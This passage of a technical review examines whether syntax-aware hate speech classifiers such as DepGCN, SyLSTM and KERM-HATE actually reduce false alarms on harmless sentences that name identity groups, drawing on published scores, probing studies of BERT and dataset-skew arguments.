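The amount of dilution depends on how many neighbours a word has, not on whether the sentence is hostile. In some harmless sentences, the identity term is not diluted at all. In "Gay men like tea", "gay" attaches to "men", whose only other neighbour is "like". After two layers, "gay" makes up 0.28 of the vector for "men", more than the 0.25 it would have in a plain average of the four words.

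These figures depend on how DepGCN divides by the number of links. With SyLSTM's formula, "gay" would have a weight of 0.22 after two layers. But SyLSTM's starting vectors come from a BiLSTM and already mix several words, so its weights don't measure the share of a single word.

DepGCN's graph doesn't show who attacks whom. "Women despise men" and "men despise women" have the same graph, like the earlier pair about racists and immigrants. With plain averaging, the vector for "despise" after two layers is 44% "despise" and 28% each noun, whichever noun is the subject.

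This result also holds for a trained network. Whatever values W and b have, each word starts with the same vector in both sentences and has the same neighbours, so every layer computes the same new vector for it. Max pooling ignores order, so the two sentences get the same score. The derivation does need some assumptions of its own:

- The starting vectors don't depend on a word's position in the sentence.
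- The two nouns have the same part-of-speech and entity tags in either role.
- The parser finds the right subject and object both times.
- The links have no labels.

Any difference in a combined model's scores must therefore come from the BiLSTM. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) note in *Schrödinger's Tree* that English marks subjects and objects mainly by their position relative to the verb, and the graph discards that position. Finnish marks them with case endings. Swapping the roles in a Finnish sentence changes the word forms, and probably their starting vectors too, so the derivation would not apply to Finnish.

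Supporters can reply that a trained network does more than average. Suppose that one entry of each word's vector, a, is 1 for words of contempt and 0 otherwise, and that another entry, g, is 1 for names of groups. Part of the first layer could then compute this for each word and its neighbours:

ReLU( 6 × (mean of a + mean of g) − 3 )

For the verb in "I despise women", the result is 6 × (1/3 + 1/3) − 3 = 1. For the verbs in "I admire women" and "I despise traffic", it is zero. The network can therefore respond to the combination without responding to a group's name on its own. The graph also limits which words the network combines. In "People who despise traffic often admire women", the result is zero for every word because no group made up of a word and its neighbours in the tree contains both "despise" and "women". An average over the whole sentence would mix those two words.

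The same formula gives 1 for "women despise traffic", a false alarm. Labels on the links solve this, because the network can then count a group's name only when it is the object. Directed links without labels don't solve it, because subject and object both depend on the verb. Direction does help with pairs such as "house guest" and "guest house", where the governing word changes.

So a graph network could learn a better rule, especially if its edges are labeled. The objection is that nothing in the design makes training choose that rule when the word alone predicts the training labels nearly as well. To refute it, researchers would have to train a graph network without a BiLSTM on skewed data, and train a second copy with trivial trees, which carry no grammatical information. The objection fails if the first network flags harmless sentences with identity terms no more often than other harmless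 sentences, while the second keeps the bias. The result for "women despise men" follows from the assumptions, so no experiment can overturn it, but data could show that few real posts depend on such a swap.

### Pretrained transformers already represent much of the syntax

BERT learned by predicting missing words in 3.3 billion tokens of English text. Doing this well takes some grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example that Kulmizev and Nivre discuss, the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. If a network has already learned such links between words, a parser adds little new information.

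Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, provided early evidence. They studied the smaller standard version of BERT, which has 144 attention heads. For each word, an attention head computes a set of weights that determine how much every word in the text contributes to that word's next vector. Clark and colleagues took the most heavily weighted word as the attention head's guess at a grammatical link, without training it on any parses. They compared the guesses with a simple rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance:

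| Relation | Best attention head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

In "I hate [group]", the group is the direct object of "hate", and BERT has an attention head that finds direct objects most of the time. No single head does well on all grammatical relations, but together they do much better. A small classifier that combined all 144 heads, using word vectors to decide which ones to rely on, found the right governing word 77% of the time. It reached only 30% on a BERT whose attention layers had random weights. Clark and colleagues concluded that syntax-aware attention already exists in BERT "to an extent".

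Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found attention heads that specialized in single syntactic relations, but none that parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. When they fine-tuned BERT on two other tasks, the relations they could extract did not change substantially. Fine-tuning a model to detect hate speech may therefore also leave these relations largely unchanged.

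Newer work mostly examines the vectors inside a model. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used a structural probe, a linear map trained so that the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of links between them in the parse. Joining the closest words then gives a predicted tree. In five models, including BERT and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, the best probes recovered between 76% and 82% of the links in newspaper sentences. The figure was 9% for a model trained only on sentences with their words shuffled, so the probe alone doesn't account for the higher scores.

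Some models may represent more than a dependency parse contains. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) describes tests on questions in which a word such as "who" belongs to an embedded clause. The question word and the clause's subject were equally far apart in the dependency trees in every condition, but in the vectors of all 13 models they were furthest apart when the clause had a finite verb. The result held when the main verb stayed the same, so that verb's meaning does not explain it.

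The structural probe recovers a tree without labels or direction, which is the same information DepGCN and SyLSTM take from a parser. If a transformer already has about four fifths of the links, the parser can add only the remaining fifth, and it will get some of those wrong on tweets. Goel and Sharma tried placing a GCN on top of BERT and found no benefit. One reason they gave, citing Clark and colleagues, was that BERT already learns fairly accurate dependencies. But they also blamed excess parameters and severe sparsity, and they published no scores for the combination, so their trial is weak evidence that the parser is redundant.

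Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, tested redundancy more directly. They first trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to parse English, and both found the right governing word for more than 90% of words. They then trained these models on inference between sentences, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning, and compared them with copies that had not been trained to parse. The parsing training had a "very limited and inconsistent effect". None of these tasks involved hate speech, but they do depend on who does what to whom.

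HateBERT and Llama Guard, both pretrained transformers, showed identity-term bias in the tests by Jin and colleagues. If they represent grammar about as well as the models in the probing studies, then access to grammar isn't enough to prevent the bias.

The best reply is that a model may represent grammar without using it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. They then tested whether models with higher probe scores were better at preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, using a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. Across the whole benchmark, no probe predicted the results to a statistically significant degree, and the structural probe explained only about 5% of the variation between models. They also compared results on individual sentences,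 using hard sets of pairs in which one link, such as that between subject and verb, was crucial. The probe and the model either both succeeded, with the probe finding the link and the model choosing the right sentence, or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time.

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, found the same gap in the wider literature. In their review of 337 articles, 85% of the 147 studies that used probes recovered syntactic information. But 81% of the work reviewed only observed models, without testing whether changing their internals changed their behaviour. Models also did worse than average on negation, which a classifier must handle in sentences such as "nobody should hate immigrants". Vigneaux and colleagues write that it is "not yet proven" that models use the structure their probes detect. Their probes did worse on links between distant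 words, and on relations whose governing words varied widely in meaning. They see the second weakness as a limit on how abstract the models' grammar is.

An explicit parse might therefore help a transformer by making relations easier to use, even if it contains little new information. Glavaš and Vulić cite several studies in which BERT gave similar predictions for sentences with normal and scrambled word order, so there seems to be room for improvement. Their own results suggest that training a model to parse does not bring that improvement.

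The redundancy argument would be wrong if giving a pretrained transformer extra layers that use a correct parse reduced false alarms on harmless sentences with identity terms, but giving it the same layers with trivial trees did not. The argument does not apply to small networks that start from fixed word vectors, such as DepGCN, because they have no learned grammar for a parse to duplicate.

### The skew is in the data

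In the invented data from earlier, counting relations instead of words lowered the toxicity probability of a harmless sentence from 0.8 to 0.33. That improvement relied on ten harmless posts in which the identity term was not the target of an attack. Five toxic posts also used the term in such a role. When all other features are neutral, naive Bayes reduces the odds to the ratio of these two counts, so small changes to the data matter a great deal:

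| Training data | Toxic posts with the term in another role | Harmless posts with the term in another role | Probability of toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 5 | 10 | 0.33 |
| The search misses nine of the harmless posts | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Annotators mark five of the harmless posts as toxic | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |

The parse is correct in every row, and the classifier uses only the relation. It still flags the harmless sentence in the last two.

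When harmless uses of a word are missing from the training data, a rule based on the word and a rule based on the relation make about the same number of training errors, so training does little to favor the better one. When the labels are wrong, the rule that fits them best is a bad rule, and a more flexible encoder will fit it more closely. For example, a classifier that correctly understood the tweet about the sports team's name would be penalized for not labeling it hate speech.

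Removing slurs and identity terms wouldn't necessarily help. Narang and Brew cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that markers of a speaker's race improperly influenced annotators' decisions. Some markers of African-American English are grammatical, such as leaving out "is" in "she nice". If annotators label tweets in this dialect as abusive too often, a classifier can learn a structural shortcut, flagging such tweets from their syntax trees alone. Datasets can contain other syntactic biases too.

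The designers of the syntactic models know about the problem. Goel and Sharma criticise earlier deep learning models that use hand-chosen linguistic features, because these features "learn inherent biases within the datasets". They expect a parse to overcome such bias because it depends on how words are arranged. But the arrangements in a dataset can also be skewed, and Goel and Sharma trained their own model on two datasets collected using keywords. Narang and Brew warn that neither of their datasets represents ordinary text, which is often more than 99% harmless, and they do not claim that their results will carry over to more natural settings.

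Their attempt at a more realistic dataset shows how easily a new skew appears. They added 11,115 harmless tweets from the Waseem and Hovy collection to the Davidson data, in which every tweet contains a term from a hate speech list. The added tweets make up 73% of the harmless class. Waseem and Hovy used different search terms, so many of these tweets probably contain no listed term. The absence of a listed term is then a strong sign that a tweet is harmless, and a classifier can do better on that class by learning this cruder lexical shortcut.

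However, a flexible encoder need not learn the shortcut. Two encoders can fit the same tweets equally well and still classify differently the kinds of harmless sentences that those tweets don't include. An encoder's design affects which rule it learns and can make some rules impossible to learn. For example, the relation extractor of Zhang and colleagues replaces names with placeholders, so it cannot learn anything from the names themselves. Design helps much less where the labels are wrong, because a classifier that avoids the error will score worse on a test set labeled the same way. Narang and Brew regard better data as an essential complement to their encoder.

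To test the objection, researchers could train several encoders on the same skewed tweets and compare those that fit the training data equally well. If the data cause the identity-term bias, all of these encoders should show about the same amount of it, and correcting the labels and adding the missing harmless posts should reduce it in all of them. The objection would be wrong if an encoder with a parse, trained on the uncorrected tweets, still raised few false alarms on an out-of-distribution test of the harmless uses those tweets lack.

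## What the models achieved on slurs and identity terms

Most syntactic classifiers matched or slightly beat the baselines in their own papers. Few of those papers report how often the classifier flagged harmless sentences that contained an identity term. The KERM-HATE paper examined this and found that its model still relied on such words. For the other models, the evidence is indirect and comes from total false alarms, scores on the hate speech class, and tests on a new target group.

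### Typed dependencies as features

Burnap and Williams ran their 2015 test on 1,901 tweets about the murder of Lee Rigby, of which 222 were hateful. A classifier using only a list of known slurs found 147 of the hateful tweets and raised 19 false alarms. When they added the syntactic dependencies most typical of hate, it found 152 with the same number of false alarms, and F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.77. The best version using only those dependencies raised no false alarms but found just 39 hateful tweets.

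Even this small gain may be overstated. Burnap and Williams write that they chose the dependencies from a tenth of the tweets and excluded that tenth from the test. But the counts in their results add up to all 1,901 tweets, so the test may have included that tenth, which would make the chosen dependencies look better than they are. They also argued that a 7% improvement matters at scale because it would find more than 3,000 extra hateful tweets in their full collection of 450,000. But the 7% is a share of the hateful tweets previously missed (5 of 75). The gain is 5 of all 222 hateful tweets, which would be about 1,100 of the 49,500 they estimated were in the full collection.

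The 2016 study is more interesting for identity terms because of how Burnap and Williams collected the tweets. For hate about sexual orientation they searched for "jason collins" in the two weeks after Collins, a basketball player, became the first active athlete in a major American team sport to come out as gay. Many harmless tweets about that news must have contained the word "gay". For race they used Barack Obama's re-election in 2012. The table gives the results of the same linear classifier with different features:

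| Features | Race: false alarms | Race: hateful tweets found (of 70) | Sexual orientation: false alarms | Sexual orientation: hateful tweets found (of 183) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 15 | 38 | 67 | 76 |
| Words and hateful terms | 13 | 50 | 60 | 78 |
| Dependencies | 3 | 20 | 2 | 41 |
| Dependencies and hateful terms | 4 | 41 | 2 | 49 |
| All three | 7 | 46 | 25 | 64 |

In the tweets about Collins, adding syntactic dependencies to the classifier's word and hateful-term features cut false alarms from 60 to 25, or from 3.7% to 1.5% of the 1,620 harmless tweets. This is probably the best published evidence that syntax keeps classifiers from flagging harmless mentions of a group. But the classifier also found 14 fewer hateful tweets, and F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.47. For race, the changes were in the same direction but smaller, and F1 stayed at 0.75. For disability, where there were only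 51 hateful tweets, dependencies made almost no difference.

False alarms may have dropped simply because the classifier flagged fewer tweets about Collins, 89 with all three feature sets instead of 138. Raising the word-based classifier's threshold could have had some of the same effect. The result fits the theory but doesn't test it, because Burnap and Williams did not compare the two classifiers at an equal number of flags or report which harmless tweets either one flagged.

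Burnap and Williams's cross-type test fits less well with the idea that a classifier learns what an attack looks like, whoever the target is. If it did, training on one kind of hate should help it find another. They trained on each of the three kinds and tested on the other two. In four of the six pairings, the classifier found no hateful tweets at all. In the other two, a model trained on the homophobic tweets, which were about Collins, found 20 of the 70 racist ones, and a model trained on the racist tweets found 18 of the 183 homophobic ones. They attribute this to racist language that the two collections shared because Collins is both black and gay.

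The features with the most weight in a model trained on all three kinds suggest why so little carried over. They include the dependencies between the words in "white people", "disabled women" and "the closet", and one that links "won" to "Obama". These features are specific to the event and the group. The classifier also had the individual words as features, so the dependencies were not solely responsible for the failure, but they did not prevent it.

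Alorainy and colleagues got much better results using learned vectors instead of a list of links. Their model, which builds on othering language, reached F1 scores of 0.81 for religion, 0.71 for disability, 0.89 for race and 0.72 for sexual orientation on datasets it had not seen. These scores make the claim about generalisation more plausible, but they don't measure how the model treats harmless tweets that name a group.

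### Scores on the standard datasets

Narang and Brew compared DepGCN with logistic regression on single words and word pairs, a BiLSTM, and a fine-tuned BERT. They trained on 80% of each dataset, tuned on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. The "extended" Davidson data are the original tweets plus harmless ones from Waseem and Hovy.

| Model | Extended Davidson: hate F1 | AUC | Original Davidson: hate F1 | AUC | Waseem and Hovy: racist F1 | Sexist F1 | AUC |
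|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 0.35 | 0.899 | 0.46 | 0.899 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.881 |
| BiLSTM | 0.31 | 0.895 | 0.52 | 0.931 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.917 |
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.953 | 0.42 | 0.942 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.945 |
| DepGCN | 0.47 | 0.918 | 0.50 | 0.926 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.926 |
| BiLSTM + DepGCN | 0.49 | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.937 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.938 |

The hate scores on the original Davidson data are the most relevant to slurs, because every tweet there contains a listed term and a classifier has to work out how the writer is using it. DepGCN scored 0.50, and the BiLSTM, which uses no parse, scored 0.52. Narang and Brew attribute this to the dataset's many slurs and direct attacks, in which related words are close together and a sequential model already does well. Their explanation is sensible, but it concedes that the parse alone did not help on the data with the most slurs.

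DepGCN looks better on the extended data, which adds harmless tweets but keeps the same hateful ones. The BiLSTM's score fell by 21 points with the added tweets, while DepGCN's fell by three. The graph may make the model less sensitive to changes in the harmless class. Alternatively, the BiLSTM may have trained badly that time, since it scored below the word-count model.

DepGCN's lead over BERT on these data is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. A tenth of the 1,430 hate speech tweets is 143, and a recall of about one half measured on 143 tweets has a standard error of about four points, which is larger than the difference between 0.47 and 0.45. Narang and Brew argue that even a slight improvement is significant because the class has so few training examples. Having few examples does make the class harder to learn, but it also makes a slight improvement harder to distinguish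 from chance. By AUC, BERT came first on all three datasets, and its F1 on sexist tweets was 0.81, against 0.74 for the best syntactic model. The syntactic models' largest lead over BERT is on hate speech in the original Davidson data, where they scored 0.50 and 0.53 against 0.42. But the BiLSTM scored 0.52 there, so a model did not need a parse to do better than BERT.

Goel and Sharma claimed a clearer win for SyLSTM. They reported weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the classes according to their size, and they gave precision and recall in the same way. Recall averaged like this is just the share of all tweets that the classifier labels correctly, so their tables also contain the accuracy. These are the figures for SyLSTM with pretrained Twitter word vectors, its better version:

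| Task | BiLSTM F1 | BERT F1 | SyLSTM F1 | BERT accuracy | SyLSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID: offensive or not | 82.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| OLID: targeted or untargeted | 85.7 | 89.6 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| OLID: individual, group or other target | 60.4 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| Davidson: hate, offensive or neither | 90.3 | 91.0 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 92.8 |

Grammar should help most on the two tasks about targets, which involve working out whom an insult is aimed at. SyLSTM's F1 was about 3.5 points higher than BERT's on both, but the two models labelled practically the same number of tweets correctly. SyLSTM's correct labels were spread more evenly over the classes, which is useful when one class is rare. The tests were also small. About 28% of OLID's 860 test tweets are offensive, so the targeted-or-untargeted task has roughly 240 tweets, and only about 27 of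 them are untargeted.

On the Davidson data, weighted F1 is a poor measure of performance on hate speech, the class that matters, because hate speech makes up only 5.8% of the tweets. If a model doubled its F1 on hate speech from 0.3 to 0.6 and changed nothing else, its weighted F1 would rise by 0.058 × 0.3, or 1.7 points. SyLSTM leads BERT by the same amount, but that lead could also come from slightly better sorting of the offensive tweets, which are the majority, with no gain on hate speech. Goel and Sharma did not publish scores for each class, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

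KERM-HATE had the largest reported gains. Mastromattei et al. trained each model ten times, on a random 80% of each dataset, and averaged the results. Macro F1, the second figure in each cell, gives every class the same weight:

| Model | Davidson: accuracy / macro F1 | Waseem and Hovy | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| BERT, words reversed | 0.66 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.38 |
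| BERT, words shuffled | 0.66 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 / 0.37 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.42 |
| KERMIT with BERT | 0.72 / 0.54 | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
| KERM-HATE | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.54 |

Of the 24,783 tweets in the Davidson data, 19,190 are in the offensive class, so a program that always answered "offensive" would be right 77% of the time. KERM-HATE's score of 0.80 is only three points above that, and the BERT model it was compared with scored 0.67, ten points below. Goel and Sharma's BERT reached 90% on the same dataset, with a different split.

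The BERT in the KERM-HATE study probably trained poorly, though the class weights may also have lowered the scores. Mastromattei et al. gave errors on rare classes more weight in training, which tends to lower accuracy. But Narang and Brew weighted their classes too, and their BERT's F1 scores on the three Davidson classes average 0.75, well above KERM-HATE's macro F1 of 0.66. The comparison on Davidson is therefore weak evidence of what a parse adds to a good BERT.

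The result on the Waseem and Hovy dataset is stronger. KERM-HATE's macro F1 of 0.86 is slightly above the average of about 0.83 for Narang and Brew's BERT. But nine accounts wrote all the racist tweets in this dataset, so a random split puts the same writers in the training and test sets. A model that encodes whole parse trees might learn a writer's habits of phrasing as easily as it learns to recognize hate.

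The shuffled-word rows show how much the classifier depends on word order. On Waseem and Hovy's data, BERT lost about 20 points of accuracy when Mastromattei et al. scrambled the words, which they took as a sign that hate speech is quite sensitive to syntax. On the Davidson data it lost one point, so the BERT trained there relied almost entirely on which words occurred and made little use of sentence structure. Mastromattei et al. nevertheless used the Davidson data to train the models for their tests of prejudice, reasoning that it should be more balanced than other collections because every class in it contains hateful terms.

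In a smaller study, *biCourage*, Wilkens and Ognibene (2021) compared two graph networks in a shared task on English hate speech. Both used the same word vectors, but one linked words by the dependency parse and the other linked all words within a window of three. The window network scored slightly higher, with a macro F1 of 0.774 against 0.755 for telling hateful or offensive posts from the rest, and 0.580 against 0.564 for naming the type. A network with both graphs did best, at 0.790 and 0.597, and beat their fine-tuned BERT. The team's entries came 21st of 56 teams and 20th of 37.

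### False alarms on harmless tweets

For identity terms, error counts matter more than F1. Narang and Brew write that on Waseem and Hovy's data, DepGCN labeled 105 harmless tweets as abusive and the BiLSTM labeled 36, although their table gives 34 for the BiLSTM.

The counts can't cover the whole test set. A tenth of the data would be about 1,620 tweets, and the table has 189. Grouping racist and sexist predictions together as "abusive" shows what the 189 probably are:

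| True label | DepGCN: abusive | DepGCN: harmless | BiLSTM: abusive | BiLSTM: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist (25 tweets) | 18 | 7 | 7 | 18 |
| Sexist (26 tweets) | 18 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Harmless (138 tweets) | 105 | 33 | 34 | 104 |

In each row, the number of tweets each model called abusive matches the number the other called harmless, except for a one-tweet difference in the last row. This would be expected if Narang and Brew had tabulated only the tweets on which the models disagreed about abuse. They don't say so, but it is hard to explain the match otherwise.

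On this reading, the table leaves out the harmless tweets that both models got right and those that both got wrong, so 105 out of 138 is not DepGCN's false positive rate. The omission doesn't change the difference between the models' false alarm counts, because tweets on which they agree add equally to both counts. DepGCN raised 71 more false alarms than the BiLSTM on about 1,110 harmless test tweets, so its false positive rate was about six percentage points higher. But it also caught 21 more of the roughly 510 abusive tweets.

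The error counts don't fully match the published F1 scores. With 71 more false alarms than the BiLSTM, DepGCN should have an F1 on harmless tweets about 0.03 lower, but the published scores differ by only 0.01 (0.88 and 0.89). The error counts may come from another training run, so the figure of six points is rough. Narang and Brew also write that DepGCN creates more false positives, so the direction is not in doubt.

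They consider this an acceptable tradeoff because they think missing an abusive tweet is worse than flagging a harmless one. That may be right for a filter that passes posts to a human moderator. But for the problem with "I am a gay man", the change is in the wrong direction. According to the argument from relations, a model with access to the parse should not flag harmless mentions of a group, but here the model with the parse flagged more harmless tweets than the model without it.

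It is unknown how many of the 105 tweets contained an identity term. Narang and Brew discuss three errors, all abusive tweets that one of the models missed. In one, a full stop was missing between two sentences, the parser joined them wrongly, and DepGCN overlooked a complaint about working with female managers. In another, the parse was correct, but the insult used "they" for a group named earlier in the sentence, and a dependency parse doesn't link a pronoun to the noun it stands for. These cases show where the parse fails to help the model detect hate, but they don't explain the false alarms.

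Goel and Sharma report no false positive rate for SyLSTM on tweets with identity terms, and no score for "I am a gay man", their own opening example, or for any sentence like it. SyLSTM's weighted precision on the Davidson data was 92.3, against 91.2 for BERT, but that average mostly reflects the offensive class. Harmless tweets containing "gay" are so few that a model could flag all of them and still reach that score. Goel and Sharma also didn't test an otherwise identical version of SyLSTM without the parse, so the cause of even the overall gain is unclear.

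### Direct tests on identity terms

Mastromattei et al. checked more thoroughly than anyone else whether a syntactic detector relies on group names. They collected two new sets of posts from 2020. One had 3,308 tweets and Instagram comments about *Black Is King*, a film they chose as a stand-in for discussion of the Black Lives Matter protests. The other had 82,801 tweets about the American presidential election. They then ran three small tests with KERM-HATE and included BERT in the first. Both models were trained on the Davidson data.

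Ten annotators labelled 34 random sentences as hate speech, offensive or neither, without seeing the models' answers. KERM-HATE matched the majority label on 41% of the sentences (about 14) and BERT on 11% (about 4). Random guessing among the three labels would match about 11 sentences, so KERM-HATE did slightly better than guessing, by a margin that could easily be due to chance, and BERT did much worse.

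A model can score so far below chance only by repeating the same mistake. Mastromattei et al. observed that BERT tended to call posts in the Black Lives Matter set offensive, and that KERM-HATE did so less. If most of the 34 sentences were harmless, the blind test is some evidence that KERM-HATE raised fewer false alarms than this BERT. But this BERT did worse on its home data than a classifier that always gives the same answer. The annotators also agreed only slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The majority label for a sentence may therefore often have been decided by a close vote.

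Next, ten annotators looked at 25 sentences along with KERM-HATE's label and coloured heat parse tree for each. They agreed with the label 52% of the time. When they disagreed, they usually said the model had focused on words for ethnicity, continents, nations or gender, or on proper names. This led to the prejudice test, in which four annotators saw the same sentences, labels and trees and judged whether the model had reached each label through some bias. They said yes in 55% of cases, and this time they agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.87.

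The result is hard to dismiss because people agreed on which decisions relied on a group's name, even though they could hardly agree on what was offensive. Mastromattei et al. concluded that syntax did not remove the prejudice, contrary to their original hypothesis.

The test doesn't show whether syntax reduced the prejudice, because nobody ran it on BERT. BERT has no heat parse tree, so the annotators could not have answered the same question about it. KERM-HATE's 55% could be a large improvement on BERT or no improvement at all. The question also encourages annotators to suspect bias, since it asks them to look for it in a picture that highlights words. And the tree leaves out the contribution of KERM-HATE's BERT half, so the annotators did not see it.

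PeerJ's *Review History* shows that the referees raised several of these problems. Two of the four called the samples very small, and one asked for at least 100 sentences. Another wanted an ablation test, which means removing the syntactic part and measuring how much performance drops. A third doubted the Black Lives Matter posts, because people of any background could have commented on the film. After the first revision, a referee noted that the sample size had apparently not changed, and the published version still has samples of 34 and 25 sentences.

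The most convincing evidence in the study is a pair of sentences. KERM-HATE labelled "Max is an African boy" offensive and "Max is an American boy" neither hateful nor offensive. The sentences have the same parse tree apart from one word, so "African" must account for the different labels. The model used a lexical shortcut even though it was built to rely on structure. Annotators are not going to disagree about this pair, because nobody would call either sentence an insult.

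One pair shows that the shortcut exists but not how common it is. To measure that, Mastromattei et al. would have needed many templates and group names, as in HateCheck. The swap doesn't require a heat tree, so they could also have run it on BERT, which would have provided the comparison missing from the prejudice test.

*Change My Mind* (Mastromattei, Basile and Zanzotto, 2022), a follow-up study, found that what KERMIT relied on depended on whose labels it was trained on. Three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and three doctoral students with Western backgrounds had separately labelled the same 1,120 tweets about Brexit. The study trained one copy of KERMIT on each group's labels, using the same encoder for both. Where both copies predicted hate speech, the one trained on the immigrants' labels drew mostly on single words, with an average depth of about 1, while the other used larger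 pieces of the tree, with an average depth of 1.7.

The study's example is the tweet "Time to kick Islam out of Britain", which both copies called hate speech. The copy trained on the immigrants' labels relied on "kick", "Islam" and "Britain", while the other relied on "time" and a large phrase at the end of the sentence. Relying on "Islam" is not an error here, because the tweet attacks Muslims and a detector of attacks on groups has to identify the group. The same copy might also rely on the word in a harmless tweet, but the study did not measure that. It does show that, given a whole parse tree, the model can rely on either words or phrases, depending on who labelled the training data.

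The accuracy figures in the follow-up are less reliable. On the students' labels, KERM-HATE reached 0.92 and BERT 0.61, but BERT's standard deviation over ten runs was 0.33, so some of its runs must have failed outright. KERM-HATE's macro F1 was 0.49, so it scored about the same as a classifier that never flags anything, which would get an accuracy of 0.92 and a macro F1 of 0.48 because about 92% of the tweets are harmless. Mastromattei and colleagues noticed that KERM-HATE did worse than plain KERMIT on the hateful class and used KERMIT for the analysis of trees.

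### Newer detectors

Researchers have kept building detectors of this kind. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Hate Speech Through Syntax Dependency Graph Convolution and Sentiment Knowledge Transfer*, combined a graph network over the dependency parse with knowledge from sentiment analysis. *Graph-Based Cross-Modal Transformer Framework for Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media Streams*, a 2025 preprint, describes a system that handles images, sound and video as well as text, and builds the text graph from a dependency parse. Not every graph network uses syntax. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) uses the same update formula as SyLSTM, but its graph's nodes are categories of hate and demographic groups, and it has no parse.

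In *LSFES*, Alromaema, Casetti and Dragoni (2025) returned to explicit features. They parsed 1,700 hateful tweets, looked for recurring templates such as subject–verb–object or adjective–noun, and wrote rules to extract matching phrases from new tweets. For example, from "Anna kills a wild wolf and takes it away", the rules extract "Anna kills", "kills wolf", "wild wolf" and "takes it". Their best classifier on the Davidson data, naive Bayes, still misclassified about 30% of the hate speech tweets, mostly as merely offensive.

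The way Alromaema and colleagues weight their features leaves room for the old problem. A phrase scores highly if its average frequency differs between the two classes by much more than it varies within them:

D = |mean in hate − mean in other tweets| / (spread in hate + spread in other tweets)

In their example, "kills wolf" has means of 0.75 and 0.10 and spreads of 0.15 and 0.05, so D is 0.65 / 0.20 = 3.25. The formula does not measure why a phrase is more common in hate speech. If the harmless tweets in a dataset rarely mention gay men, the adjective–noun pair "gay men" will have a high D, and the system will give it a large weight. The template then replaces a one-word shortcut with a two-word one, much as the link for "black people" did in Burnap and Williams's list ten years earlier.

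Apart from the small tests of KERM-HATE, no parse-based hate speech detector seems to have a published score on HateCheck or any other set of harmless sentences with identity terms. This is partly because HateCheck appeared in 2021, a year after DepGCN. But the template method of Dixon and colleagues was already three years old in 2021, and SyLSTM came out when both HateCheck and that method were available.

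Such tests are routine for classifiers that don't use a parse. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) describes six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets that include Davidson's and Founta's, and tests them with HateCheck sentences about women and Muslims. For each sentence, the study estimates the identity term's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is high if changing the term tends to change a verdict of hate speech. Sufficiency is high if the verdict tends to stay the same when the term is kept and the rest of the sentence changes. High sufficiency suggests that the classifier will also flag harmless sentences containing the term. The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs, so it would work unchanged on DepGCN or SyLSTM. If the argument from relations is right, identity terms should have high necessity and low sufficiency in a syntactic model,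 because an attack needs a target but mentioning a group isn't enough to make a sentence an attack.

*Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis using Semantic Blinding and Semantic Propagation* (2024) describes a sentiment analysis model that comes closer to what the argument requires. Like DepGCN, it builds a graph from the dependency parse, but it keeps the labels on the links. More importantly, it hides the words. The network receives only each word's part of speech and emotional content, and it passes the emotion through the sentence along the links. "African" and "American" are both adjectives, so if neither has any emotional content, a model of this kind must give the two sentences about Max the same score. A hate speech detector can't use this design unchanged, because hiding the words also hides whether the target of an attack is a protected group or something else, such as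 traffic. It would have to keep that one fact, for instance by replacing every group's name with the same placeholder, as Zhang and colleagues did with people's names in relation extraction.

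## Whether syntax is what produces the gains

A detector that uses a parse differs from its baseline in more than its use of syntax. SyLSTM, for example, adds a graph network on top of a BiLSTM. This gives the model more layers and weights, and the parse's links between words shorten the path between distant ones. Any of these changes could raise the score even if the links carried no syntactic information. The SyLSTM paper has no ablation. Removing the graph network would show whether it helps but not why, because that would also remove the extra weights and the shorter paths.

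A better control is to train the same network twice on the same data, once with a parser's trees and once with trivial trees built by a fixed rule. If the network does better with the parser's trees, syntax contributed to the gain over the baseline. If the two versions tie, the gain came from something else.

In hate speech detection, the closest comparison to this control is Wilkens and Ognibene's, where a graph of neighbouring words scored slightly higher than a graph of syntactic dependencies. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

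### Ten tasks with the tree replaced

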